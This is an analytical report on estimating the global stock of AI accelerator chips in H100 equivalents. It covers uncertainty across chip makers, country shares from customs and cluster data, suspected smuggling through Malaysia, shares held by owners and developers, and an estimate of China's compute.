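Service life matters more if the count covers only chips used to train the most advanced models. Epoch AI found that, for Nvidia's V100 and later designs, the median time from a leading chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. Excluding chips past that age would have removed only the A100 and its variants by the end of 2025, less than 2% of capacity. The H100 reached that age in 2026, and excluding it and the H200 would remove over four million H100e.

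### How errors combine

If the error for each maker is half the width of its range in the first table, the errors are 1.9 million H100e for Nvidia, 1.0 million for Google, 0.3 million for AMD, 0.2 million for Amazon and 0.1 million for Huawei. If all the estimates are wrong in the same direction, these errors add up to 3.5 million H100e, or 20% of the total.

If the errors are independent, an overcount for one maker will often offset an undercount for another. The combined error is then the square root of the sum of the squares:

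√(1.9² + 1.0² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²) = 2.2 million, or 13%.

For the full 20 million, that gives a range of about 17.5–22.5 million. Most of the error comes from the Nvidia estimate, so perfect knowledge of the other four makers would only reduce the error from 2.2 million to 1.9 million.

Two revisions in early 2026 show this kind of cancelling. Epoch AI added about 0.8 million H100e in January, when it revised the mix of TPU models, and removed about 0.7 million in March, when it adopted Amazon's own Trainium2 count. The world total barely changed, although the figures for Google and Amazon changed a great deal.

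Errors within one maker's figures are much less likely to cancel. Epoch AI uses the same price range for a B200 in every quarter, so if the price is too high in one quarter, it is probably too high in all of them. Treating the estimates for each chip and quarter as independent would greatly understate Nvidia's error, putting it at about 0.5 million H100e, or 4%, instead of 1.9 million.

Some errors also affect several makers at once. SemiAnalysis supplies evidence on H100 prices, the cost of Blackwell racks, the timing of Trainium deliveries and the number of Huawei chips. If the firm is generally too optimistic about AI hardware, that bias could affect the estimates for Nvidia, Amazon and Huawei. Epoch AI also uses memory prices to estimate both what a TPU costs and how much more a B300 should sell for than a B200. If memory costs more than assumed, the TPU and the B300 are probably more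 expensive than estimated, which would make both counts too high.

The error in the world total is therefore probably between 13% and 20%, if the makers' ranges are right. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of makers, it would be 17%.

### Errors outside the simulation

Epoch AI gets the intervals in its chip components data from 10,000 random draws. Running a million draws would make the ends of the intervals more stable, but the intervals wouldn't reflect the real uncertainty any better. The program varies only the inputs its author selected, within ranges the author chose, and treats everything else as certain.

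One example is a bookkeeping error in Epoch AI's separate data on who owns AI chips. Epoch had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, which inflated the world total by around a million H100e, or 5%, until staff corrected it in April 2026. No range of prices would have accounted for this mistake. This correction and the TPU and Trainium2 revisions all came within about three months, and each was worth 4–5% of the world total.

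An estimator can also choose a range that is too narrow. The January data had no interval for Trainium2, only the note "Relatively confident that total Trainium2 shipments were >2M in 2024-2025", but Amazon then announced 1.4 million.

The Huawei estimate has a similar weakness. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 450,000–620,000 H100e for 2025, based mainly on SemiAnalysis's count of the newer Ascend 910C. One of the main rival estimates, from the research firm Bernstein, falls below that interval. Bernstein expected 350,000 chips each of the 910B and 910C, which would be about 390,000 H100e. Epoch AI warns readers not to take its ranges for Huawei's chip numbers too literally.

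Simulations can include impossible results. In about 5% of the draws for 2025, the tracked companies used more high-bandwidth memory than the world produced, according to Epoch AI. Discarding those draws would lower the top of the interval. This is one of the few ways to narrow an interval without new sales data, but it only works if the memory estimate is sound.

Past revisions are probably the best guide to errors that nobody has thought of. If an estimate has repeatedly moved by 5% for reasons outside the simulation, the next version should include at least that much extra error. Adding an independent 5% to an error of 13% only raises it to 14%. This allowance does not cover a mistake much larger than any found so far.

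### What to publish with a total

Two published totals can differ a lot without either being wrong. On 8 January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a world total of more than 15 million. By May, Epoch AI's figure was 20 million. The May figure was for the end of 2025, and the January one came out before Nvidia had reported its sales for the last two months of that year, so the difference doesn't show that the stock grew by a third in four months.

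A published total should come with the following information, shown here for the figure of 20 million.

| Item | Entry for the 20 million |
|---|---|
| Date | Chips sold by 31 December 2025 |
| Boundary | Data-centre AI chips from the main designers; gaming and car chips excluded; other makers probably under 10% |
| Unit | H100e, by dense 8-bit speed |
| Lag | None applied; about 16 million running if installation takes one quarter |
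| Retirement rule | None applied; about 19.4 million with the rates in the vintage table |
| Interval | 17.5–22.5 million if makers' errors are independent, 16–24 million if they all go the same way |
| Revisions | TPU capacity raised 36% in January 2026; Trainium2 count cut by 44% in March 2026 |

The entry for revisions is the easiest to leave out. It needs both the old and new figures so that a government comparing this year's total with last year's can tell new chips from corrections to the old count.

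## Dividing the total by country

Customs records are the best public evidence on where AI chips have gone. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72% of the computing capacity added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. These shares come from the AI Chip Imports explorer, a database Epoch AI launched on 27 October 2026.

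The growth trend from the previous section implies that chipmakers had sold about 32 million H100e by mid-2026. If the country shares apply through that date, about 23 million went to the United States, about 3 million to China, and about 6 million to all other countries combined. The shares are based on where the chips are located, not who owns or uses them.

### Following chips out of Taiwan

The method depends on nearly all advanced AI chips being packaged in Taiwan, as the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. Those chips must leave Taiwan before they can run in Texas or Malaysia, so Taiwan's exports show their first destination. The main exception is China's own chips, which Epoch AI adds from data on domestic production.

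The first destination is often only a stop on the way. A factory in Mexico, for instance, may build the chips into servers and send them to the United States. For each country, the estimator therefore needs

chips added = imports − exports + domestic production.

Suppose Taiwan exports 100 chips: 30 to the United States, 50 to Mexico and 20 to Malaysia. Mexico sends all of its chips on to the United States inside servers, and Malaysia sends five to Singapore. (The numbers are invented.)

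| | Imports | Exports | Chips added |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Mexico | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Malaysia | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Singapore | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| **Total** | **155** | **55** | **100** |

The United States ends up with 80% of the chips but only 52% of the recorded imports, because the trade statistics count 55 of the chips twice.

Customs offices mostly publish values in dollars, but subtracting exports from imports in dollars doesn't work here. At the 2024 prices used earlier, 50 bare H100s cost $1.4 million, while servers containing them cost about $1.9 million. If Mexico imported the chips and exported the servers, it would appear to have exported about half a million dollars' worth of chips more than it imported. The estimator has to convert each flow into a number of chips before subtracting, using a price that fits that stage of production.

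National shares are more robust than totals to errors that affect every country equally. If the assumed price is 15% too low for every country, all the national counts are too high by the same proportion and the shares stay the same. The shares are distorted only by errors that differ between countries, such as a wrong mix of chip models or a missed re-export.

The American share seems to be rising. 何 reports that the United States received 78% of the new capacity in the first half of 2026. If the 72% includes those six months, the American share up to the end of 2025 was about 68%.

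China's share depends on the unit. It has about 18% of the chips but only 10% of the capacity, so its average chip has about half the capacity of the average chip elsewhere. 何 attributes this to export controls and China's reliance on weaker chip models.

### What the tariff codes cover

Customs officers sort goods using the international Harmonized System (HS), which has no code solely for AI chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia classifies its servers under 8471.50 and its accelerators under 8473.30, which covers computer parts, but the codes alone can't distinguish AI servers from cheap laptops.

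A careless choice of customs code can produce a ranking of countries that has little to do with AI. OEC BotMarket's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses 8542.31, the code for processors and controllers, as a proxy for AI chips, and 8471.80 for servers. Nvidia uses neither code for its finished products. World imports under 8542.31 were $304 billion in 2023, about eight times Nvidia's compute revenue for nearly the same period, so most of those imports must have been other kinds of processor. Hong Kong, China, Singapore and South Korea lead the resulting table, and the United States looks like a minor buyer.

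The United States looks like a minor chip importer partly because Americans buy many of their chips inside finished machines. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, gives figures for chips of all kinds. The United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips and makes roughly 10%, so its net imports should be about 15% of world production. But American importers recorded only $40 billion of chips in 2023, or 3% of world imports.

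Taiwan is hard to find in international trade data. World Trade Atlas, a site that maps trade flows, uses a database called BACI, which puts Taiwan's exports in a category named "Other Asia, nes" (not elsewhere specified). That category had the largest share of the world's integrated circuit exports in 2024, at 23.9%. Taiwan's own customs statistics are a better source for tracing AI chips. World Trade Atlas also doesn't subtract re-exports, which inflates the figures for trading hubs. Hong Kong is especially problematic because United Nations data list it separately from China, so a chip that travels from Taiwan through Hong Kong to Shenzhen counts as an export twice.

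Even with the right code, converting the value of a country's imports into H100e requires knowing which chips it bought. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion of H20s, equal to about 220,000 H100e, before the United States blocked their export in April 2025. Dividing that $18 billion by the price of an H100 would overstate the total nearly threefold, at about 640,000 H100e.

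The declared value can also be misleading. A package that leaves Taiwan before Nvidia has sold it might be declared at close to its production cost, which for an H200 is about an eighth of the sale price. Weights and unit counts are a useful check where customs offices publish them, although one "unit" could be a single board or a rack with 72 GPUs.

### The Malaysian gap

A legal shipment should normally appear twice in the world's trade data, as an export and as an import. Mirror statistics compare the two records. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that in 2024–25 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports.

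Smuggling would produce a gap in this direction. US rules bar the most advanced chips from China, and since 2025 Malaysia has required a permit to ship AI chips of American origin. Smugglers therefore have good reason to deceive Malaysian customs but much less reason to deceive Chinese customs, because selling these chips is legal in China.

Malaysian officers have caught shippers making false declarations. In June 2026 they seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport that the shipper had described as "computer components", as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*. In a later case, the servers were declared as electric components (*Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, Fortune, 2026). Both shippers meant to send the servers on to another place in Asia. The seizures show how shippers can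 disguise servers, but they happened after the period the gap covers and together equal less than 1% of its value.

Mirror records often disagree for innocent reasons, and an estimator has to rule these out before treating the $3.2 billion difference as smuggling.

| Innocent explanation | Could it account for the gap? | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Importers usually include freight and insurance in the value, and exporters don't | No, it normally adds a few per cent | Compare weights or units |
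| Goods leave in December and arrive in January | Only a small part of a two-year gap | Use a longer period |
| China records where a server was made, Malaysia where it went next, such as Hong Kong | Possibly much of it | Trace Malaysia's server exports to Hong Kong and Singapore |
| The two countries put the same machine under different codes | Possibly much of it | Repeat the comparison with computer parts included |
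| Malaysia leaves out goods that only pass through a port or free zone | Possibly much of it | Obtain transit and free-zone records |

Price mark-ups can't close the gap either. *Diversion and resale* suggests that smuggled servers sell for up to twice the maker's price, but doubling Malaysia's $0.6 billion gives only $1.2 billion, still far below $3.8 billion.

If the check on codes shows the missing servers in Malaysia's figures for computer parts, the cause could be an honest difference in classification or the kind of false declaration that the officers found at the airport. It would be more informative to see whether a similar gap exists for laptops, or existed for servers before the United States restricted chip exports in October 2022. A gap that opened only for servers, and only after the controls, would be hard to explain innocently.

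The gap also doesn't show what was in the servers. Some may have been ordinary machines without AI chips, and others may have held H20s from before the export ban. Juniewicz describes the pattern as "consistent with" smuggling, and the trade totals alone don't support a stronger claim.

If all $3.2 billion was spent on AI servers, the number of chips depends on their generation. Complete H100 servers cost about $38,600 per GPU, so the total would be 83,000 H100e. Blackwell racks cost $36,000 per GPU, so the total would be 89,000 chips, or about 222,000 H100e. The true figure would be lower if the Chinese import values include a smuggler's mark-up. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that a total of 660,000 H100e were smuggled to China through 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

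An error of 222,000 H100e would have little effect on the estimate for the world's largest holder but a considerable effect on estimates for smaller ones. It would equal about 1% of the world total at the end of 2025 and about 11% of China's total. It would also distort Malaysia's figure, because chips that leave without a record are still counted there.

Company records can reveal gaps between the number of chips imported and the number installed. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks. The imports contained at least 136,000 GPUs, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to press reports quoted by Epoch AI. Some of the other roughly 50,000 may have been in storage or in transit. A national estimate based on imports would have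 assigned all 136,000 to the countries that received them.

### Adding up known clusters

The other way to estimate national shares is to list every large group of AI chips that has been reported and add up their capacity by country. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) did this and put about 75% of the listed capacity in the United States and 15% in China. Britain, Germany and Japan, which used to be leading supercomputing countries, had marginal shares.

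A list like this covers only clusters that somebody has disclosed or discovered. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, a chart based on Epoch AI's cluster data, includes only 482 of an initial 786 clusters, because the rest lacked a confirmed location or a performance figure. The chart gives the United States 77.6% of "global" throughput and China 10.8%. These are shares of the 482 clusters, and nobody knows whether the missing clusters are divided among countries in the same way.

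The cluster data probably don't cover all countries equally well, because owners differ in how much they disclose. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026), who used the same data, included only verified Chinese systems and told readers to treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds. China's share of the total isn't necessarily too low, however, because the list leaves out American clusters as well. The 15% share in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* is higher than the 10% from customs records. Part of the difference may arise because the cluster data measure 16-bit speed, which favours older chips. The two figures also cover different periods, and the American share has been rising.

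| Estimate | What it covers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imports explorer | Capacity added since 2022, 8-bit speed assumed here | 72% | 10% |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | Listed clusters, early 2025 | 75% | 15% |
| Visuals for Humans | 482 clusters, 16-bit speed | 77.6% | 10.8% |

The last two rows have the same origin, as do many of the other figures in circulation. *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a chart from the bank MUFG, also gives 75% and 15%. It credits Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, whose source is also Epoch AI. Someone who found the 75% in a bank report, a central bank's note and a research paper might think that three groups had confirmed it, when all three had used the same list.

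MUFG also writes that the United States "controls" this capacity, but the list shows only where the machines are, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* warns against inferring from their location who uses them.

Estimates from customs records and cluster lists both put the American share at roughly 70% to 80%. Because they rely on different evidence, that range seems safe. The evidence for China is weaker, and raising its share from 10% to 15% would increase its estimated capacity by half.

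### Cloud regions

Cloud companies publish where they rent out each type of chip, and researchers at the University of Oxford and the OECD have used such lists to study which countries have AI computing within their borders. The locations are reliable because customers choose a region when they rent.

But a region appears on the lists whether it has a hundred chips or a hundred thousand, so counting regions would give a small country with one modest data centre far too large a share. The lists also omit chips that companies keep for their own use. The lists are better for finding out whether a country has *any* AI chips for rent than for dividing a world total.

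### Planned sites in the United Arab Emirates

Some widely shared charts show the United Arab Emirates with 23 million H100-equivalents. This figure cannot be a count of existing chips, because all countries other than the United States and China combined had received only about 6 million by mid-2026.

The implied electricity use is also implausible. Even if every chip were a Blackwell, the Emirates would need about nine million. At 1,000 watts per chip, doubled to cover the rest of the data centre, the chips and their data centres would draw about 18 gigawatts, roughly thirty times the capacity of OpenAI's data centres at the end of 2024.

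The likely explanation is that the charts include planned sites. Epoch AI's data cover both existing and planned clusters, and some planned ones have no completion date. Federal Reserve staff put the planned clusters in a separate chart and assigned the undated ones to 2030. Anyone who adds up the whole column without checking each cluster's status will count clusters that may never open. This most raises the ranking of countries like the Emirates, which have announced a few enormous sites but have few working data centres.

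A milder version of the problem may affect a figure from July 2026. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang 2026) reports that more than 60 very large sites, operating or under construction, represent about 12 million H100e, or 27% of the world's *deployed* capacity. That implies a world total of 44 million, well above the roughly 32 million the sales trend gives for that date. Sales may have grown faster than the trend, or the 12 million may include unfinished sites while the 27% does not. In the second case, only about 9 million H100e (27% of 32 million) was running at these sites.

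To avoid this, an estimator can keep separate columns for operating capacity, capacity under construction and announced capacity, and count only operating capacity in the national total. A site that opens in stages needs an entry in more than one column.

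## Dividing the total by owner and user

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A count by owner mostly leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which own almost none of the chips they run.

Epoch AI assigns a rented chip to the cloud company that rents it out and doesn't apply strict legal tests of ownership. It credits all of Colossus 2, a data centre near Memphis, to the AI developer xAI (now part of SpaceX), although outside investors own part of it. It counts the chips at Stargate Abilene, a campus in Texas, as Oracle's. Other companies own at least part of that site, and OpenAI uses the computers.

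Companies' in-house chips are the easiest to assign. Epoch AI counts every TPU as Google's and every Trainium as Amazon's. That worked through 2025, but Anthropic has since ordered $21 billion of TPUs for itself. Broadcom's chief executive has spoken of one gigawatt of TPUs for Anthropic in 2026, which Epoch AI converts to about 600,000 chips, or 10–20% of the year's TPU production.

### Splitting Nvidia's sales

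Nvidia doesn't name the final buyers in its filings, and the direct buyers are often server makers. About a fifth of Nvidia's revenue comes from customers with headquarters in Taiwan, who pass most of the hardware on to American and European companies. Nvidia's executives do tell investors roughly what share of data-centre revenue the largest final buyers account for, which is usually about half.

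Nvidia reports how much of its data center revenue comes from its largest customers, but the group of companies it counts has changed. For most of 2025, "large cloud service providers" accounted for about 50%. Epoch AI takes this to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, because Meta doesn't run a cloud business. Adding Meta brings the share to about 60%. For the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia gave "slightly over 50%" for the top five, including Meta. An estimator who missed the change would think the share had held steady when it had fallen by several points.

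Epoch AI splits this share between companies by averaging estimates from analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia. Bloomberg's figures are shares of Nvidia's total revenue. About 88% of that revenue came from data centres in 2024, so Microsoft's 19% of the total becomes about 21% of data-centre revenue.

| | Share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, 2024 | Epoch AI's share for most of 2025 |
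|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | 5% | 7–8% |

Epoch AI raised Meta's share from 11% to 13% after comparing it with the company's capital spending. At 11%, the part of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen in 2025, during an AI building boom. At 13%, it rises slightly. The test is weak, though. A second calculation, which estimates each company's Nvidia spending from its capital spending, gives about 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft. Neither calculation works well for Google or Amazon, because both also spend heavily on their own chips and Amazon builds warehouses too.

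The last step is to convert shares of revenue into shares of chips. Hyperscalers pay about 5–10% less for servers than smaller cloud companies do, according to SemiAnalysis. If their share of the market is h and their discount is d, the average price is (1 − hd) times the full price, while a hyperscaler pays (1 − d) times the full price. For each dollar, a hyperscaler therefore gets

(1 − hd) ÷ (1 − d)

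times as many chips as the average price implies. With h at 50%, this is 1.03 to 1.06, so half of the revenue buys 51–53% of the chips.

Nvidia's newer results allow a partial check of Epoch AI's assumption about the hyperscalers' share. In the quarter to July 2026, hyperscalers accounted for $48.7 billion of $89 billion in data-centre revenue, or 55%, according to S&P Global (2026). Their spending had grown 102% in a year, while other customers' spending had grown 138%. These growth rates imply that the hyperscalers' share in mid-2025 was 59%, close to what Epoch AI assumed.

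The following quarter fits less well. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) gives hyperscalers $60.1 billion of $107.6 billion, or 56%. Its growth rates imply that they accounted for $35 billion, or 69%, a year earlier. Slightly over half of the next quarter's revenue would have been about $33 billion, a decrease, yet Nvidia said at the time that hyperscaler revenue had increased. Nvidia may have redrawn its categories since then, or one of the growth rates may be wrong.

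### Owners at the end of 2025

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (April 2026) ranked Google as the largest owner, with around 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total. The table adds later figures from Epoch AI's documentation. The row for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle is the hyperscalers' 71% share minus Google's and Meta's shares.

| Owner | Million H100e | 90% interval | What the figure covers |
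|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 4.3–5.9 | Chips sold |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle | about 6.9 | not published for the group | Chips sold |
| Meta | 2.3 | 1.9–2.8 | Chips sold, without its own designs |
| Chinese companies | just over 1 | not given | Legal sales only |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 0.81–0.87 | Chips running or about to be installed |
| xAI | 0.55 | not given | Mostly chips running |

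Epoch AI first put the hyperscalers' share at about two-thirds, then raised it after correcting the double count of Oracle's chips described earlier. Removing that million H100e from the world total raises a 68% share to 71%, so the correction alone accounts for the increase.

We can sometimes tell which of two owners has more chips even when their estimated ranges overlap. Suppose Nvidia has sold between 11 and 15 million H100e, of which company A has 15% and company B has 13%. A's range is 1.65–2.25 million and B's is 1.43–1.95 million. These ranges overlap, but A has more whatever the total, because an error in Nvidia's sales changes both companies' figures by the same proportion.

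These figures also go out of date quickly. Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 equal more than half of the TPU capacity Google owned at the end of 2025.

### CoreWeave, the best-documented owner

CoreWeave is the largest of the "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. It reported having 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts of data-centre power capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts a year later. It added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts in 2024, or 1,472 watts per added GPU.

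Nearly all of those were H100s and H200s, which draw 700 watts each, about half of that figure. Processors, networking and other equipment use the rest. Epoch AI separately estimated 1,454 watts from server specifications. The close match suggests that CoreWeave's megawatts refer to computing equipment, not the whole building with its cooling.

For 2025, CoreWeave published only its power capacity, which rose by 490 megawatts to 850. To convert this into chips, Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave bought the same mix of models as Nvidia's other customers outside China. It also assumes that chips entered use one quarter after sale in early 2025, with the delay falling to about five weeks by the end of the year. At 2,080 watts per B200 and 2,258 per B300, the new capacity held about 247,000 GPUs. Together with the earlier chips, this gives 497,000 GPUs, or 781,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 758,000–805,000.

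CoreWeave had also bought chips that it hadn't yet installed, which bring the total to about 520,000 GPUs, or 852,000 H100e. (Epoch AI's documentation puts the uninstalled chips at 79,000, but its own two totals differ by only 23,000.)

CoreWeave's revenue provides a check on the estimate of its fleet. If H100s and H200s rented for $2 an hour, Blackwells rented for $3 and customers paid for 80% of the hours, the estimated fleet would have earned $4.93 billion in 2025, compared with the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported. But a fleet 10% smaller with 89% of its hours rented would have earned the same. CoreWeave also added more than half of the year's new megawatts in the last quarter, so the newest and most powerful chips contributed little to the year's revenue, and an error in their number would barely change the calculated total.

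Another of Epoch AI's checks suggests the interval is too narrow. Stargate Abilene has about 864 H100e per megawatt. At that rate, CoreWeave's 850 megawatts would power 734,000 H100e, which is below the interval.

The interval is narrow because Epoch AI treats CoreWeave's figures as exact and varies only Nvidia's sales, the installation delay and the power that Blackwell systems need. It doesn't vary the assumption that CoreWeave bought the average mix. If a tenth of the power added in 2025 went to H100s instead of Blackwells, the fleet would be 21,000–26,000 H100e smaller, a difference about as large as the lower half of the interval.

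### The "Other" category

Roughly a quarter of the capacity of Nvidia's chips, or more than 3 million H100e, belongs to owners that Epoch AI can't list individually. Dozens of neoclouds probably own most of it. Tesla has disclosed 120,000 H100e. Nvidia says 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025 came from "sovereign AI", projects that governments promote to build up computing in their own countries. Companies own many of these projects, and some of those companies are neoclouds, so adding the two groups together would count some chips twice.

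Epoch AI estimates "Other" by subtracting the known owners' chips from Nvidia's total, so any error in the known owners' figures also changes "Other". Nvidia had sold about 13 million H100e by the end of 2025. If the hyperscalers had 55% of that instead of 60%, "Other" would be larger by 650,000 H100e, or about 20%, while the hyperscalers' total would fall by only 8%.

### Who uses the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates the capacity available to five large AI developers at the end of 2025, whether or not they own it. A developer counts as using all the chips at its disposal, even idle ones.

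| Developer | Million H100e | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its own figure of 1.9 gigawatts |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips and an estimate of DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | OpenAI's estimate of 1.4 gigawatts |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips and an estimate of the lab's share |
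| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Known data centres |

The evidence is strongest for OpenAI. Epoch AI converts OpenAI's gigawatts into chips in much the same way as CoreWeave's megawatts, but allows a 10% chance that OpenAI was counting the power of whole buildings. OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, $16.3 billion in 2025, implies 1.64 million H100e, nearly the same as the estimate from power. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when spending implies 506,000 H100e and power implies 384,000.

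The estimate for Anthropic depends on a memo that OpenAI, its main competitor, wrote for investors. According to the memo, Anthropic has about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, measured by power, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and it rents many Trainiums and TPUs, which cost less than Nvidia's chips. These factors could explain part of the gap, but it is still a good reason for a wide interval.

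To estimate DeepMind's share, Epoch AI starts with the 4.98 million H100e that Google owns and estimates that 3.42 million were running. Google says about half of its AI computing serves its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models use 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall, which comes to 1.58 million H100e. Epoch AI similarly guesses that Meta's lab uses about half of Meta's running chips. Meta mostly uses the rest to choose the posts and advertisements that people see on its apps.

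The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the roughly 16 million that were running, assuming installation takes one quarter. Dividing by the 20 million sold would give 31%, which understates the share.

Developers also differ in how they account for their cloud partners' services. When a customer uses one of Anthropic's models through Amazon, Anthropic pays for the computing, and Epoch AI counts it as Anthropic's. When a customer used an OpenAI model through Microsoft in 2025, Microsoft paid for the computing, so Epoch AI leaves it out of OpenAI's total. Including it could raise OpenAI's figure by up to 25%, to about 2.2 million H100e.

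### Megaspeed: one chip, several countries

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, bought Nvidia servers, installed them in South-East Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, explains that such rentals are generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, though a US rule of November 2026 now restricts them.

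A server that Megaspeed installed in Malaysia and rented to Alibaba counts towards Malaysia by location, Singapore by registered owner and China by user. Megaspeed's parent company is harder to determine. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. *New York Times* reporters who visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in 2025 found two employees and heard that most of the directors were based in China. This evidence does not prove that a Chinese company controls Megaspeed, but an estimator who relied only on the company's registration would miss it.

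Nvidia's first count of Megaspeed's chips was short by roughly 50,000. After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

Epoch AI doesn't list Megaspeed separately, so it presumably counts Megaspeed's chips under "Other". Epoch AI's China total leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. If each of the 136,000 chips Megaspeed imported equals one H100, counting them under China instead would raise the Chinese total of about a million H100e by 14%.

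### Counting each chip once

Adding the chips owned to the chips used counts rented chips twice. The hyperscalers own about 14.2 million H100e and the five developers use about 6.1 million, but most of the 6.1 million is already in the 14.2 million. The sum also leaves out other owners. It comes to 20.3 million, which is almost exactly the world total, so the match could be mistaken for confirmation of the figures.

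An estimator can avoid this by giving each group of chips one row, with its quantity entered once and its owner, location and user as labels. This example uses figures from around mid-2026, except that Abilene's is from March and Megaspeed's covers imports up to November 2025, at one H100e per chip.

| Group of chips | H100e | Location | Owner | Owner's parent | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Rainier, Indiana | 670,000 | United States | Amazon | Amazon (US) | Anthropic |
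| Stargate Abilene | 510,000 | United States | Oracle | Oracle (US) | OpenAI |
| Colossus 1 | 280,000 | United States | SpaceX | SpaceX (US) | Anthropic |
| Megaspeed's imports | 136,000 | South-East Asia, some unconfirmed | Megaspeed (Singapore) | Unclear, ties to China | Alibaba and others |
| **Total** | **1,596,000** | | | | |

The total of 1,596,000 H100e, grouped by user, is 950,000 for Anthropic, 510,000 for OpenAI and 136,000 for Chinese companies. Grouping by owner changes the names but not the total. If several customers share a data centre, the estimator can split its row among them. Where the user isn't known, recording "unknown" is better than repeating the owner's name.

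Some chips have an intermediary between their owner and their user. Microsoft, for example, rents computing from neoclouds and rents it out to its own customers, so Microsoft and the neocloud may both include the same chips in their stated capacity. A separate column for the intermediary would prevent double counting.

Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) follows a similar rule. It counts Nvidia GPUs under their owner or operator, doesn't count them again under their tenants, and separates chips that are deployed, being installed or only announced.

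Each row also needs a date, because the user can change while the chips stay where they are. SpaceX's own AI lab was using Colossus 1 until May 2026, when Anthropic agreed to rent all of it. Google, the largest owner, was due to start renting 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX in October.

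## Counting chips that official records miss: the case of China

Chinese companies have access to about 2.8 million H100e, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a 2026 count by Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk. About half of that comes from legal imports and Chinese-made chips, for which companies publish at least some figures. The other half is smuggled chips and chips rented abroad, for which the evidence is much thinner.

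| Source of chips | H100e | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Company accounts |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Analysts' estimates and company reports |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | Court cases and press investigations |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | Known data-centre projects, plus a guess at unknown ones |
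| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8–4.8 million** | |

The low and high ends of the total are the sums of the four low ends and the four high ends, which assumes that all four estimates are wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the range is roughly 2.2–4.0 million. Nearly all of the upward uncertainty comes from the last two sources.

Smuggled and rented chips add nothing to the world total, because their makers have already recorded them as sales to somebody else. An estimator who counts them as China's must subtract them from the total for another country or user. The same chip can also be counted in both categories. For instance, some of the chips Megaspeed bought may appear in one estimate as rented to Chinese companies and in another as smuggled.

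### Legal imports

Chinese companies have legally bought about two million foreign AI chips since 2020, by Zakaria's count. Three-quarters of them were H20s, which supply just under half of their combined computing capacity. The H800, which the United States allowed for only a year, makes up 6% of the chips and a quarter of the capacity.

The A100s that China bought before October 2022 are the hardest to count, because Nvidia sold the same model everywhere. The later A800, H800 and H20 are easier because Nvidia designed them for China, so an estimate of their total sales is also an estimate of Chinese purchases.

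Since December 2025 the United States has also allowed sales of the H200, which counts as one H100e, to China. IFP, an American think tank, calculated that delivery of the H200s on order would give Chinese AI labs about four times as much computing power as the chips China could make itself in 2026. But Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026.

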